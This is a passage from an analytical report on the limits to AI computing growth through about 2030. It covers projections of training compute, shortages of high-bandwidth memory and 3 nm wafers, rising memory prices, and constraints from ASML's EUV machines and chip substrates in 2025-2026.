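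Such a system would have the computing capacity of about 20 million H100s. Using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, it could complete a training run of 2e29 FLOP in about five months. Extending the past growth of the largest systems therefore gives about the same result as the constraints in Epoch AI's study. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the paper's four authors list Epoch AI as an affiliation and both studies extend trends from the same boom.

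Pilz and colleagues were not worried about chip supply. Using Epoch AI's growth rates, they estimated that factories would make 7.4 million to 144 million AI chips in 2030, so the leading system would need 1% to 27% of a year's output. The 144 million figure starts from 4.5 million chips a year, which is too high because it combines two years of H100 output and assumes that Nvidia made 4 million in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated 2.7 million for that year, including the H200. But both production figures allow for only five years of growth, and 2030 is six years after 2024. If output grew for six years from 2.7 million, it would reach 13 million to 173 million chips, and the leading system would need about 1% to 15% of it.

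The main difficulty was supplying electricity. A 9-gigawatt site would use the output of about nine nuclear reactors, far more than any industrial facility used in 2025. Pilz and colleagues thought a 2-gigawatt site was feasible in 2028, but expected that developers would later have to spread training over several sites.

Their data also show that training compute grew both because systems got bigger and because the largest training runs lasted about 40% longer each year. If that lengthening continued, a run in 2030 would take 16 months, by which time newer chips and better methods would have overtaken it. Once developers stop lengthening their runs, their systems will have to grow faster to keep training compute on its trend. The projected 2 million chips may therefore be too few for a developer that wants to stay on the trend beyond 2030.

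Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Companies rarely publish details of their systems, so Colossus was the largest known system but not necessarily the largest in existence.

### Skilled people as a limit until 2034

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt examined the growth of the factories themselves over about a decade in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, presented in July 2025 at the *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* at ICML, a large machine learning conference. They argue that a shortage of skilled people will restrict how fast the industry can add manufacturing capacity. Expanding capacity alone is therefore unlikely to bring the world's cumulative computing capacity above 1e36 FLOP by 2034. That makes some scenarios in which AI soon transforms the world less likely, although they still consider a large expansion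 plausible.

Reaching the limit of 1e36 FLOP would take 16 trillion H100s running for a year, since one H100 at its full rated speed does 6.3e22 FLOP in that time. If production followed the middle row of the table above until the end of 2034, all the chips made since 2024 could have done about 1e33 FLOP by then, a thousandth of the limit. Even if the number of chips made doubled every year, the total would stay below 1e34. The argument therefore doesn't conflict with Epoch AI's estimate for 2030, and counts mainly against scenarios in which chip production suddenly grows far faster than it does today, for example because AI takes over much of the work.

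There is good evidence that skilled workers are scarce, at least in the United States. Only about 3% of American engineering students enter the chip industry, according to The Star's *Chip worker shortfall endangers factory revival* (2026), which reports on an analysis warning of delays to new plants. Experience in building chip factories matters too. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* says that factories in East Asia have reached volume production 28 to 32 months after construction began. Projects in the United States and Europe take longer, partly because companies there had not built chip factories on this scale for decades and few construction workers know how to build them.

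An engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States disagrees that people are the main limit. In *why agi may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the engineer notes that entry-level technicians can start after courses of 8 to 10 weeks and that a full qualification takes two years. Other delays are harder to shorten. A wafer can spend months in production, and to improve the yield of a new process, engineers have to run real wafers through thousands of steps, find the defects and try again. The engineer guesses that if an AI did all office and engineering work at ten times human speed, the capacity for advanced chips would grow 17% to 18% a year instead of 14%.

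If that guess is roughly right, even an unlimited supply of engineers would add only a few percentage points to annual growth. The training times are convincing evidence that the shortage of technicians can be solved, but they are less relevant to construction crews and senior engineers, whose skills come from having built and run factories before.

### Longer waits between investments

In 2025 Epoch AI published an argument that growth in AI computing would slow well before it reached physical limits. The argument rests partly on the claim that investors would not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. They would pay for perhaps ten times more computing, wait until the new models were in use, and look at the revenue before deciding on the next step. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and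 chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

Second, each step takes longer than the one before. A small developer can rent GPUs that already exist, while a very large one has to wait for someone to build the data centre, the power plant or even the chip factory. Epoch AI estimated these lead times as follows.

| One developer's investment in computing | What the developer has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
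| under $30 million | rented GPUs | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | delivery of its own GPUs | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | a new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | new equipment in existing chip factories | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

From top to bottom, investment rises 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four to five years, or about one year for each tenfold increase in investment. The estimate for a new factory includes planning and permits as well as construction. New equipment takes two years because ASML, which supplies much of it, needs 12 to 18 months to deliver, and the factory then has to install it and raise yields.

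Epoch AI used the example of OpenAI, whose computing equipment was worth more than $15 billion in 2025 and was growing in value about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, the total would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years, around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it to reach $1 trillion around 2035.

The longer delay comes from letting the waits accumulate from one step to the next. A delay of one year per factor of ten would otherwise total 1.8 years, because growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 factors of ten. The length of each wait is also uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is a year, but it later refers to eight months and considers four months plausible.

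The slowdown would not affect training runs immediately. Epoch AI thought developers could increase training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of their chips for training. This would leave fewer chips for experiments, and the share cannot rise indefinitely.

Investors don't have to wait for the results of one project before they start the next. If companies order new data centres while earlier ones are still under construction, a long lead time delays every project but doesn't slow the growth from one to the next. Lead times that keep getting longer would still slow growth, but by less than if investors waited. If OpenAI's lead times lengthened by one year with each tenfold increase, its growth would fall from 2.2 to about 1.8 times a year, and it would reach $1 trillion around 2032 or 2033.

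Companies in the chip supply chain already invest before the revenue arrives. Nvidia places orders a year ahead of sales, and TSMC has ordered new packaging equipment every year before its customers had made money from the chips it was already packaging. Epoch AI acknowledged that investors might learn enough from tests of new models to commit money before the models earn any.

Companies can also shorten the lead times. xAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days, while a project of that size normally takes one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and large data centres can open one building at a time. Negele found in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* that chip designers could bring a new GPU from finished design to mass production faster if they spent more than currently makes commercial sense. That would get better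 chips to customers sooner, but it would not add factories.

Chip factories are the hardest case. Even the 28 to 32 months McKinsey reports for East Asia covers only the time from the start of construction. There is no example of a chip factory built as fast, relative to the norm, as the Colossus data center. Overlapping projects help only if chipmakers are willing to start building before they are sure of demand.

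### The projections compared with 2025 and 2026

The four studies measure different things, so their results can't be ranked on one scale. Their assumptions are easier to compare.

| Study | Assumed growth | Main limit | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | 30–100% more chips a year, each 44% faster | electricity, then chips | training run of 2e29 FLOP feasible by 2030 |
| Pilz and colleagues, April 2025 | 1.6 times as many chips per system a year, each 1.6 times as fast | electricity at a single site | leading system with 2 million chips in June 2030 |
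| Negele and colleagues, July 2025 | large expansion plausible | skilled people | cumulative capacity below 1e36 FLOP until 2034 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 2.2 times a year for OpenAI, then slower | lead times and uncertain returns | $1 trillion of computing in 2035, not 2030 |

Packaging capacity grew faster than Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed. The study used a forecast of 33,000 to 35,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024. At TSMC's planned growth of 60% a year, capacity would have reached about 87,000 by the end of 2026. The latest estimates for that date are 120,000 to 140,000, about 50% more. Growth of around 90% in both 2025 and 2026 is close to the top of the study's range, and capacity grew even faster in 2024. The study also started from too few chips, since Nvidia sold more than the 2 million H100s planned for 2024.

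The assumption that chips would get 44% faster each year has been about right so far. Two years of that growth would make a chip about 2.1 times as fast, and Nvidia's B200 has 2.3 times the H100's rated speed.

If the number of chips produced grows 60% a year and their speed grows 44% a year, the computing capacity produced each year would double every 10 months. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips has also doubled every 10 months. Epoch AI's measured doubling time for all AI chips is slightly shorter, at about nine months.

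Epoch AI's prediction that electricity would run short before chips does not fit 2026 so far. In May, CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reported that company leaders planning to expand their computing consistently named AI chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck. An executive at Broadcom said TSMC was reaching the limits of its production. CNAS adds that each company's tightest constraint depends on the contracts and facilities it already has. Chips were scarce even though the industry had made more than Epoch AI expected, so the study underestimated demand more than supply. Its prediction about electricity was also for 2030 and could still prove correct.

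Wafers may become a limit sooner than the study implied. The four largest AI chip designers used only 10% to 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, below the 20% that Epoch AI assumed for the whole period to 2030. But their share is rising, and *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on the growth of AI video, projects that the move to 3 nm processes will raise it considerably.

The projected trend for single systems can be compared with companies' plans, but there are few measurements. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system in June 2026 would have 300,000 chips, cost $14 billion and need 600 megawatts. The data centre company Crusoe aimed to have about twice as much power, 1.2 gigawatts, at its campus in Abilene, Texas, during 2026. The plans that Epoch AI listed in 2025 compared less favourably with the trend for 2030. Meta did not expect its Hyperion site, with more than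 1.5 gigawatts, until late 2029 or 2030, when the trend would reach 9 gigawatts.

Chip sales do not yet show the slowdown that Epoch AI predicted. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products rose 162% in fiscal 2025, more than three times the 50% yearly growth that *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* had called "blistering" in 2023. By October 2026, its data centre revenue was running at about $430 billion a year. This growth is only weak evidence against the lead-time argument, because most of it came from packaging lines, added memory production and existing wafer factories, all of which companies can expand in two years or less. New wafer factories have the longest lead times. A factory started in mid-2026 would reach volume production in late 2028 or early 2029, even if it were built as quickly as factories in East Asia.

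## The shortage of high-bandwidth memory, 2025 to 2026

In early 2025, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) replaced packaging as the main limit on AI chip output. TSMC could nearly double its packaging capacity in a year by buying equipment, but memory makers also need new factories, and few of those will open before 2028. The shortage has spread to the ordinary memory in phones, PCs and cars, because HBM uses wafers that could otherwise make ordinary memory, and it needs about three times as many per gigabyte.

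### How manufacturers build a stack

Manufacturers connect the DRAM dies in an HBM stack with electrodes that run through thousands of tiny holes in each die. These connections are called through-silicon vias. According to the hardware news site ServeTheHome, SK Hynix etches the holes, fills them with copper and adds metal wiring. It then thins the wafer, finishes the back and cuts out the dies for stacking.

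The finished dies are 30 to 50 thousandths of a millimetre thick, according to TrendForce, and must be that thin to fit within the height of the stack. The industry standard for HBM4, the newest generation, sets that height at 775 thousandths of a millimetre for stacks of both 12 and 16 dies. Sixteen dies of 50 thousandths each would exceed it even without the base die, so stacks with more dies need thinner ones, which are harder to handle.

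Manufacturers also use different methods to join the dies. SK Hynix injects a liquid between them and hardens it, while Samsung and Micron put a film between the layers and bond them with heat and pressure. SK Hynix says its method is more efficient and removes heat better. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but TrendForce did expect it to ship 59% of all HBM in 2025, compared with about 20% each for Samsung and Micron.

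One fault can make a whole stack useless. If faults occur independently and the manufacturer can't repair them, then

share of good stacks = (share of layers without a fault)^number of layers

If 99% of layers are good, 92% of 8-die stacks work, as do 89% of 12-die stacks and 85% of 16-die stacks. If 97% are good, the shares fall to 78%, 69% and 61%. That two-point difference would hardly matter in ordinary memory, but it reduces a manufacturer's output of working 12-die stacks by about a fifth. TrendForce describes the yield of the vertical connections as a critical bottleneck at 12 or 16 layers.

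SK Hynix tests each finished stack before sending it for packaging. This keeps a bad stack from ruining an interposer and a computing die, but the good memory dies in that stack are still lost.

### Three times the wafers per gigabyte

Making a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity as making a gigabyte of DDR5, the standard memory for new servers and PCs, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, called this a "3-to-1 trade ratio" and said it would rise with each generation of HBM. By mid-2026, Micron's operations chief put the ratio at more than three to one, according to S&P Global (2026).

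The research firm TechInsights attributes the ratio to HBM dies being larger than ordinary ones for the same amount of memory, and to further losses in stacking and testing. Its explanation appears in *AI가 바꾼 공식* (박, 2026), a Korean news report on a National Assembly seminar. *Masters of the Supply Chain* (Bajarin, 2026), an analyst's note, also uses a ratio of three, though that figure may simply come from manufacturers. The ratio depends on yield, so SK Hynix's and Samsung's may differ from Micron's.

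Shifting wafers to HBM reduces the total amount of memory produced. For example, a hypothetical company that makes ordinary memory on 100,000 wafers a month and moves 20,000 of them to HBM loses 20% of its ordinary output. The HBM it gains holds a third as many gigabytes as the memory it gave up, so its total output in gigabytes falls by about 13%.

### More chips, with more memory in each

The H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, the B200 has 192 and the B300, a later Blackwell chip, has 288. Nvidia would need about twice as much HBM to make B300s as to make the same number of H200s, and about three times as much if it also made 50% more chips.

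Some of that growth only keeps pace with faster processors. The B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's rated speed, so its memory works out to 83 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, compared with 80 for the H100 and 141 for the H200. Designers have since also added memory beyond what is needed to keep pace. The B300 has 50% more than the B200, and Google's TPU v7 is also memory-heavy.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, based on the accounts it built to track packaging. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. HBM's share of component costs grew from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two thirds by the end of 2025.

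Micron's estimates of the HBM market lead to a similar result. They put the whole market at $16 billion to $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. If HBM made up half of the four designers' spending in 2024, they spent about $11 billion on it that year and $31 billion in 2025, so their share of the market would have risen from 60–70% to almost 90%. Epoch AI's quarterly figures show them taking nearly all the supply in the second half of 2025.

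Part of that increase came from the loss of Chinese buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024, worth $1.4 billion, as Chinese customers stocked up before new US export controls cut them off. That is enough for 1.4 million AI chips at five stacks each, the number in a standard H100. By value, the shipments equaled more than a fifth of the world's HBM supply in the following quarter.

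When China stopped buying, the American designers' share of the market would have jumped even if they had bought no more than before, so the jump in the first quarter of 2025 is weak evidence of a shortage. The rest of 2025 is better evidence, because the designers' share kept climbing after China had left the market, while stocks of some chip packaging built up. TechInsights expects the United States to account for 97% of HBM demand in 2026.

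### Contracts and deposits in 2026

Micron expected rapid growth in the HBM market before the shortage but still underestimated it. In its *Fiscal Q1 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024), Micron forecast that the market would quadruple from $16 billion in 2024 to about $64 billion by 2028. A year later, it forecast around $100 billion for 2028, more than buyers spent on all DRAM in 2024. By then, Micron had agreed on prices and quantities for all the HBM it would make in 2026.

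Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that SK Hynix and Samsung had effectively sold out as well. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines. Such offers are unusual in a business where buyers have generally been able to wait for prices to fall, and they suggest that customers cared more about securing supply than about the cost of the equipment.

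By August, Nvidia had committed to buying up to $160 billion of memory, partly through an agreement with SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. That is more than four times the entire HBM market in 2025, and Nvidia has also made other commitments to its suppliers.

At the old price of $15 per gigabyte, the most likely figure in Epoch AI's estimate of the B200's cost, Nvidia's $160 billion commitment would buy the memory for 37 million B300s. Bajarin estimates that Nvidia has secured about 650,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, enough for roughly 10 million packages of the B200's size. At that rate of production, the memory would last more than three years. The commitment more likely combines several years of supply with much higher prices, and it may also include ordinary memory.

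Micron's revenue reached $54.2 billion in the quarter that ended in early September 2026, almost five times as much as a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). DRAM revenue grew 27% from the previous quarter, as prices rose by roughly 17% to 19% and the amount of memory shipped increased by only about 5%. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, reached 87%, up from 57% three quarters earlier.

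Micron has signed 26 long-term contracts under which customers must pay for agreed quantities even if they no longer want them. It expects these contracts to bring in more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. Customers have backed them with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. *美光电话会*, 鲍's Chinese account of Micron's call with investors, reports that the contracts represent about $150 billion of future sales and that customers had claimed over 75% of Micron's 2027 output by the end of September.

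### Higher prices for phones, PCs and graphics cards

The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip was $8.70 in October 2025. By September 2026 it had risen to $48, according to Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. Such a chip holds two gigabytes, so the price per gigabyte rose from about $4.35 to $24. Ordinary memory now costs more per gigabyte than HBM probably did in 2025.

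HBM is only partly responsible for the wider memory shortage. AI servers also contain a lot of ordinary memory, and Fortune (2026) reports that each has eight to ten times as much DRAM as a traditional server. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, cites estimates that data centres will use 50% to 70% of all memory chips made in 2026. Phone makers would therefore be competing with AI companies for memory even without HBM.

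CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* attributes the consumer shortage mainly to manufacturers favouring HBM. This made financial sense at first. The wafer capacity needed for one gigabyte of HBM can produce three gigabytes of ordinary memory. In October 2025, those three gigabytes would have sold for about $13, while one gigabyte of HBM sold for around $15.

By September 2026, those three gigabytes were worth $72. Making HBM at close to 2025 contract prices had become a poor use of a wafer, even before the extra cost of stacking. Micron told investors that sharp price increases for 2027 had narrowed the gap between its margins on HBM and on ordinary DRAM, which implies that HBM had been less profitable. Manufacturers have kept making HBM because they signed contracts and expect demand for it to grow faster. AI chip designers now have to outbid phone and server makers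 for wafers, which will make AI chips more expensive.

Device makers have passed on much of the cost. DRAM can account for up to 30% of the component cost of a phone or laptop, according to CSIS. Dell planned to raise PC prices by 15% to 20% going into 2026. Apple raised the starting prices of its iPhone 18 Pro models by $100, then reportedly cut component orders for them. Herbst cites an IDC forecast that smartphone shipments will fall 16.7% this year. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) describes sharp increases in the price of PC graphics cards. Ericsson has reported higher costs for its mobile phone masts.

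Micron's consumer business was its only unit to ship less memory in the latest quarter than in the one before, yet it had a gross margin of 88%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Smaller buyers can't always get memory at the contract price. Gerry Chen, chief executive of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, said suppliers were not delivering enough under the company's contracts, so it was buying the rest on the open market for 30% to 50% more.

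Apple wants US permission to use some Chinese memory. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker and the fourth largest in the world, is on a Pentagon list of companies linked to the Chinese military. TechInsights expects CXMT to devote most of its new capacity to ordinary memory for now. Its chips could therefore help phone and PC makers fairly soon, but they would help AI chip designers only if Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron responded by moving more wafers to HBM.

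### When new factories could end the shortage

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said earlier in 2026 that the shortage would not ease until 2028. In September he warned that it could be worse in 2027 than in 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*). Chen expects the worst period, when "even money can't buy goods", to last until mid-2027, and does not expect supply to meet demand before the second half of 2028.

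The large manufacturers expect an even longer shortage. SK Hynix said in October that it would last until 2030. In December 2025, Micron expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026, and in June 2026 it extended that to beyond 2027. It expects 2027 and 2028 to be tighter than 2026 and says it cannot see when supply will catch up with demand.

These companies profit when customers believe that memory will stay scarce, because worried customers sign long contracts and pay deposits. Team Group, whose quarterly revenue reached a record as memory prices rose, has a similar interest. Tan does not, since people who can't afford memory buy fewer PCs with Intel processors. So his forecast is more persuasive evidence about 2027 than theirs, though he knows no more about the factories than they do.

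The construction schedules support a long shortage at least through 2027. Micron publishes the most detail.

| Project | Expected start of output |
|---|---|
| Micron, Singapore (HBM packaging) | 2027 |
| Micron, first Idaho factory | mid-2027 |
| Micron, expansion in Japan | second half of 2028 |
| Micron, second Idaho factory | late 2028 |
| Micron, first New York factory | 2030 |
| Samsung and SK Hynix, four factories in south-western Korea | no date; the government wants the site ready within five years |

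The first wafers from a new factory add little to supply, because engineers still have to raise the yield. Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expects the new factories to reach volume production only in late 2027 or 2028. Micron brought its first Idaho factory forward by a few months, but says the cleanrooms where chips are made now take longer to build. The four Korean factories, which will cost 800 trillion won, could hardly affect the market before the 2030s.

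Until then, the manufacturers can increase output by moving existing factories to newer processes, which fit more memory on each wafer. They could have expanded sooner. IDC (2026) attributes the shortage partly to deliberate restraint by the main producers, who put profit ahead of volume. They cannot add much capacity in 2027 because new factories take too long to build, but they made the decisions that led to this before the boom.

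### The risk of too much memory

Memory makers have repeatedly responded to high prices by building factories that open at about the same time, causing prices to collapse. Shih has warned that new supply has ended every previous memory boom. In the CSIS analysis *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) treats future overcapacity as a risk alongside the present shortage. In *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, Wang (2026) reports that investors were already worrying about overcapacity in July, when a rally in memory stocks stalled. Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, likewise sees the risk arising when the new plants start up.

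TechInsights thinks AI has changed the pattern. Its strategy chief, Dan Kim, argues that AI companies' demand for memory won't disappear easily because they have begun to make money from their services, and that HBM will keep absorbing wafers that would otherwise flood the market.

The two sides largely agree about supply. Counterpoint Research, which has become more worried about a surplus, expects DRAM capacity to grow 50% between 2026 and 2028, with new production arriving over six months earlier than it had thought. Micron, which expects the shortage to continue, forecasts that the industry's DRAM shipments will grow by just over 20% in each of those two years, or about 50% in total. Capacity and shipments differ somewhat because newer processes increase the memory per wafer and HBM reduces it, but the forecasts are close enough that the disagreement must be mostly about demand.

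A modest change in AI demand would have a large effect on the rest of the market, because manufacturers can make three gigabytes of ordinary memory in place of every gigabyte of HBM that AI companies decide not to buy. Suppose, hypothetically, that HBM takes a quarter of all DRAM wafers in 2026 and total capacity grows 50% by 2028. If HBM output grows 40% a year, the wafers left for ordinary memory increase by 35% over the two years. If HBM output stays flat, they increase by 67%. Phone and PC makers might easily absorb the first increase after years of shortage, but the second would probably cause prices to fall sharply.

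Orders may also overstate today's demand, as they may have for H100s in 2023. Counterpoint Research warns of a scramble in which server buyers order the same memory from more than one supplier.

Long-term contracts should make orders harder to cancel than in past cycles, but they protect Micron less than their dollar value suggests. The company expects revenue of about $61.5 billion in its next quarter. At that rate, its $150 billion of contracted sales equals less than two and a half quarters of revenue, and the $32 billion that customers have put up equals about half a quarter. If prices collapsed, customers would have a strong incentive to renegotiate the sales not backed by that money, and a manufacturer might agree to keep them as customers.

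## Limits in wafers, substrates and electricity in 2026

In 2026 the shortage spread to advanced logic wafers, which had been the easiest input to get in 2023. Most AI chip designers moved to TSMC's 3 nm process at about the same time. They can't get much more of its output by outbidding phone makers, because they will soon be using nearly all of it. Wafers and memory will probably limit the supply of AI computing in 2027. TSMC plans to open four new 3 nm factories in 2027 and 2028. By 2028, electricity could be scarcer than chips.

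### Why outbidding phone makers worked until 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used about a tenth of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025. They could have doubled their share if other buyers had given up 11% of their wafers. They could also afford to pay more than phone makers. The computing dies in a B200 cost about $900 and the chip sells for at least $30,000, so if wafer prices doubled, Nvidia could cover the increase by charging 3% more.

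Wafers were therefore a soft limit, meaning one that a buyer can get past by paying more. This works only while AI uses a small share of the supply. If the number of wafers is fixed, then

greatest possible growth = (1 ÷ AI's share) − 1

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60% of the output of TSMC's 3 nm process in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If total output is fixed, AI's use can grow only by displacing other uses. It can grow by 900% from a share of 10%, by about 67% from a share of 60%, and by only 16% from a share of 86%.

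The share is so high because nearly every new AI chip uses the 3 nm process. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4 nm process, which belongs to the 5 nm family, but their successor, Rubin, uses 3 nm. Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X also use 3 nm, as do the CPUs and many of the networking chips installed alongside them. According to TrendForce, most high-end phone and PC processors were still on 3 nm too, so they competed with AI chips for the same wafers. Samsung and Intel are behind TSMC at 3 nm, and designers usually choose a process one to three years before production, so customers could not quickly switch manufacturers.

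SemiAnalysis counts CPUs and networking chips as AI demand, while Epoch AI's figure of a tenth counts only AI chips, but across all advanced processes. The two can still be roughly compared. Phone makers were due to get 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026. Phones and PCs together get about 40%, so total output must be more than 1 million wafers and AI's share more than 600,000. World supply of advanced wafers was about 3 million a year in early 2025. AI's 3 nm wafers alone would be roughly a fifth of that, not counting wafers for Blackwell.

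Weak phone sales could free some capacity for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the phone makers' 3 nm wafers to AI would let TSMC make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. That is only six or seven Rubins per wafer, compared with about 20 working B200s under Epoch AI's assumptions. Chiam and colleagues therefore probably reserved some wafers for the other chips in a Rubin rack. IDC's forecast of a 16.7% fall in smartphone shipments makes this shift more plausible than it was in March, but TSMC's revenue from phone chips rose 10% in the third quarter of 2026.

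### TSMC's new 3 nm factories

TSMC was slow to expand. Its capital expenditure did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, according to Chiam and colleagues. It now lacks the cleanroom space for more equipment. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some production steps to other factories.

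TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target. It has made an exception for 3 nm, and in October 2026 it announced one more factory. 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's investor call, gives the date.

| 3 nm factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
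| Tainan, additional factory | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC is also converting equipment from 5 nm to 3 nm, which is faster than building new capacity. But this reduces capacity for the 5 nm family, which AI companies still need for Blackwell and other chips.

In October TSMC confirmed that its capital expenditure for 2026 would be $60 billion to $64 billion, a record. It gave no figure for 2027, though it expects to spend much more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. Analysts' average forecast for 2027 is about $75 billion, and UBS expects $90 billion.

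Most of this spending won't add to chip output for a while. A factory takes two to three years to build, according to a remark from TSMC's April call reported in TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). The additional factory in Tainan is due to start production only 15 to 20 months after the announcement, which suggests TSMC had already prepared the site or begun construction. Output rises slowly once volume production begins, so a factory that starts in late 2027 will contribute mainly to chips sold in 2028.

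TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, would not predict when supply would catch up with demand. He said in October that the gap was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their demand while TSMC expanded, according to Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026). TSMC is discussing cooperation with Terafab, a chip factory project that Tesla and SpaceX started, but Wei insists that TSMC must operate any shared factory. Some customers are turning to TSMC's competitors, and Samsung has won part of the production of Tesla's AI chips.

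### How many wafers an EUV machine can process

Every new 3 nm factory needs EUV machines from ASML. ASML (2026) planned in July to make about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026 and 30% more, or about 85, in 2027. It was considering another 30% increase in 2028, to about 110.

In July ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, thought this would be enough. By October he was saying that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand" of customers, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers had asked about ordering machines for 2029 and 2030. Delivery takes more than a year from the order. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML is trying to increase output by shortening its tests and using more of its cleanroom space for production.

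A rough formula gives the number of wafers one machine can process:

wafers a year = exposures per hour × hours in a year × uptime ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

ASML says its current main EUV machine can expose 230 wafers an hour. Assuming it runs 80% of the time and each 3 nm wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, one machine can process about 81,000 wafers a year (230 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ÷ 20).

Actual output is probably less than half of that. In an interview for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin GPUs takes about 55,000 3 nm wafers, plus wafers for memory and other chips (notes by Kandek, 2026). Together, these wafers need 2 million EUV exposures a year from 3.5 machines, or about 65 an hour per machine. At that rate, one machine can process 29,000 3 nm wafers a year. An older SemiAnalysis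 estimate of 15,000 wafers a month from ten machines is equivalent to 18,000 a year per machine.

Memory makers' orders also suggest the rated speed is too optimistic. In *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, Chen (2026) infers from the size of an SK Hynix order that the company's EUV machines handle well under 100 wafers an hour. He thinks the patterns may need longer exposures than the rating assumes, or the machines may be idle much of the time. A range of 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a year fits these estimates better than 81,000.

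TD Cowen analyst Krish Sankar estimates that TSMC could get 38 of ASML's 88 EUV machines in 2027 but wants about 45 (Lapedus, 2026, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*). Seven more machines could process 140,000 to 210,000 3 nm wafers a year, enough for 2.5 to 4 gigawatts of Rubin GPUs. TSMC is competing for EUV machines with memory makers, which bought almost half of ASML's new systems by value in the second quarter of 2026.

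ASML's machine count understates the growth in capacity, though. In Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the machines it will ship in 2027 are faster on average than this year's, so 30% more of them will add about 45% more wafer capacity. Chipmakers are also buying upgrades for machines they already have, which add capacity without new floor space.

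EUV machines are still a soft limit for AI, because AI companies can bid for capacity now used for other chips where a factory can be adapted. About 300 machines are in use, according to Kandek's notes. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, making the chips for 16 gigawatts a year would occupy only 56 of them, and the rest mostly make chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. Kandek's notes give an upper limit of about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030, but reaching it would take every EUV machine. Another assumption in the notes is that ASML will ship slightly more than 100 machines a year by then, a rate ASML now hopes to exceed in 2028.

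### Substrates and glass cloth

The substrate is the base of a chip package. It connects the fine wiring of the interposer to the much coarser wiring of the circuit board and carries power to the chip. Manufacturers build it from thin layers of copper and insulating film around a stiff core reinforced with glass cloth. Large packages need a cloth called T-glass, which expands very little when heated and so helps keep the package flat. The Japanese company Nitto Boseki makes most T-glass.

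Demand for substrates grows faster than the number of chips because packages keep getting bigger. The largest CoWoS package in volume production in August 2026 has almost three times the interposer area of an H100, and the substrate underneath has to be even larger. *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) reports that the supply of high-end substrates will fall short of demand in 2026 and that the gap will likely widen in 2027 and 2028.

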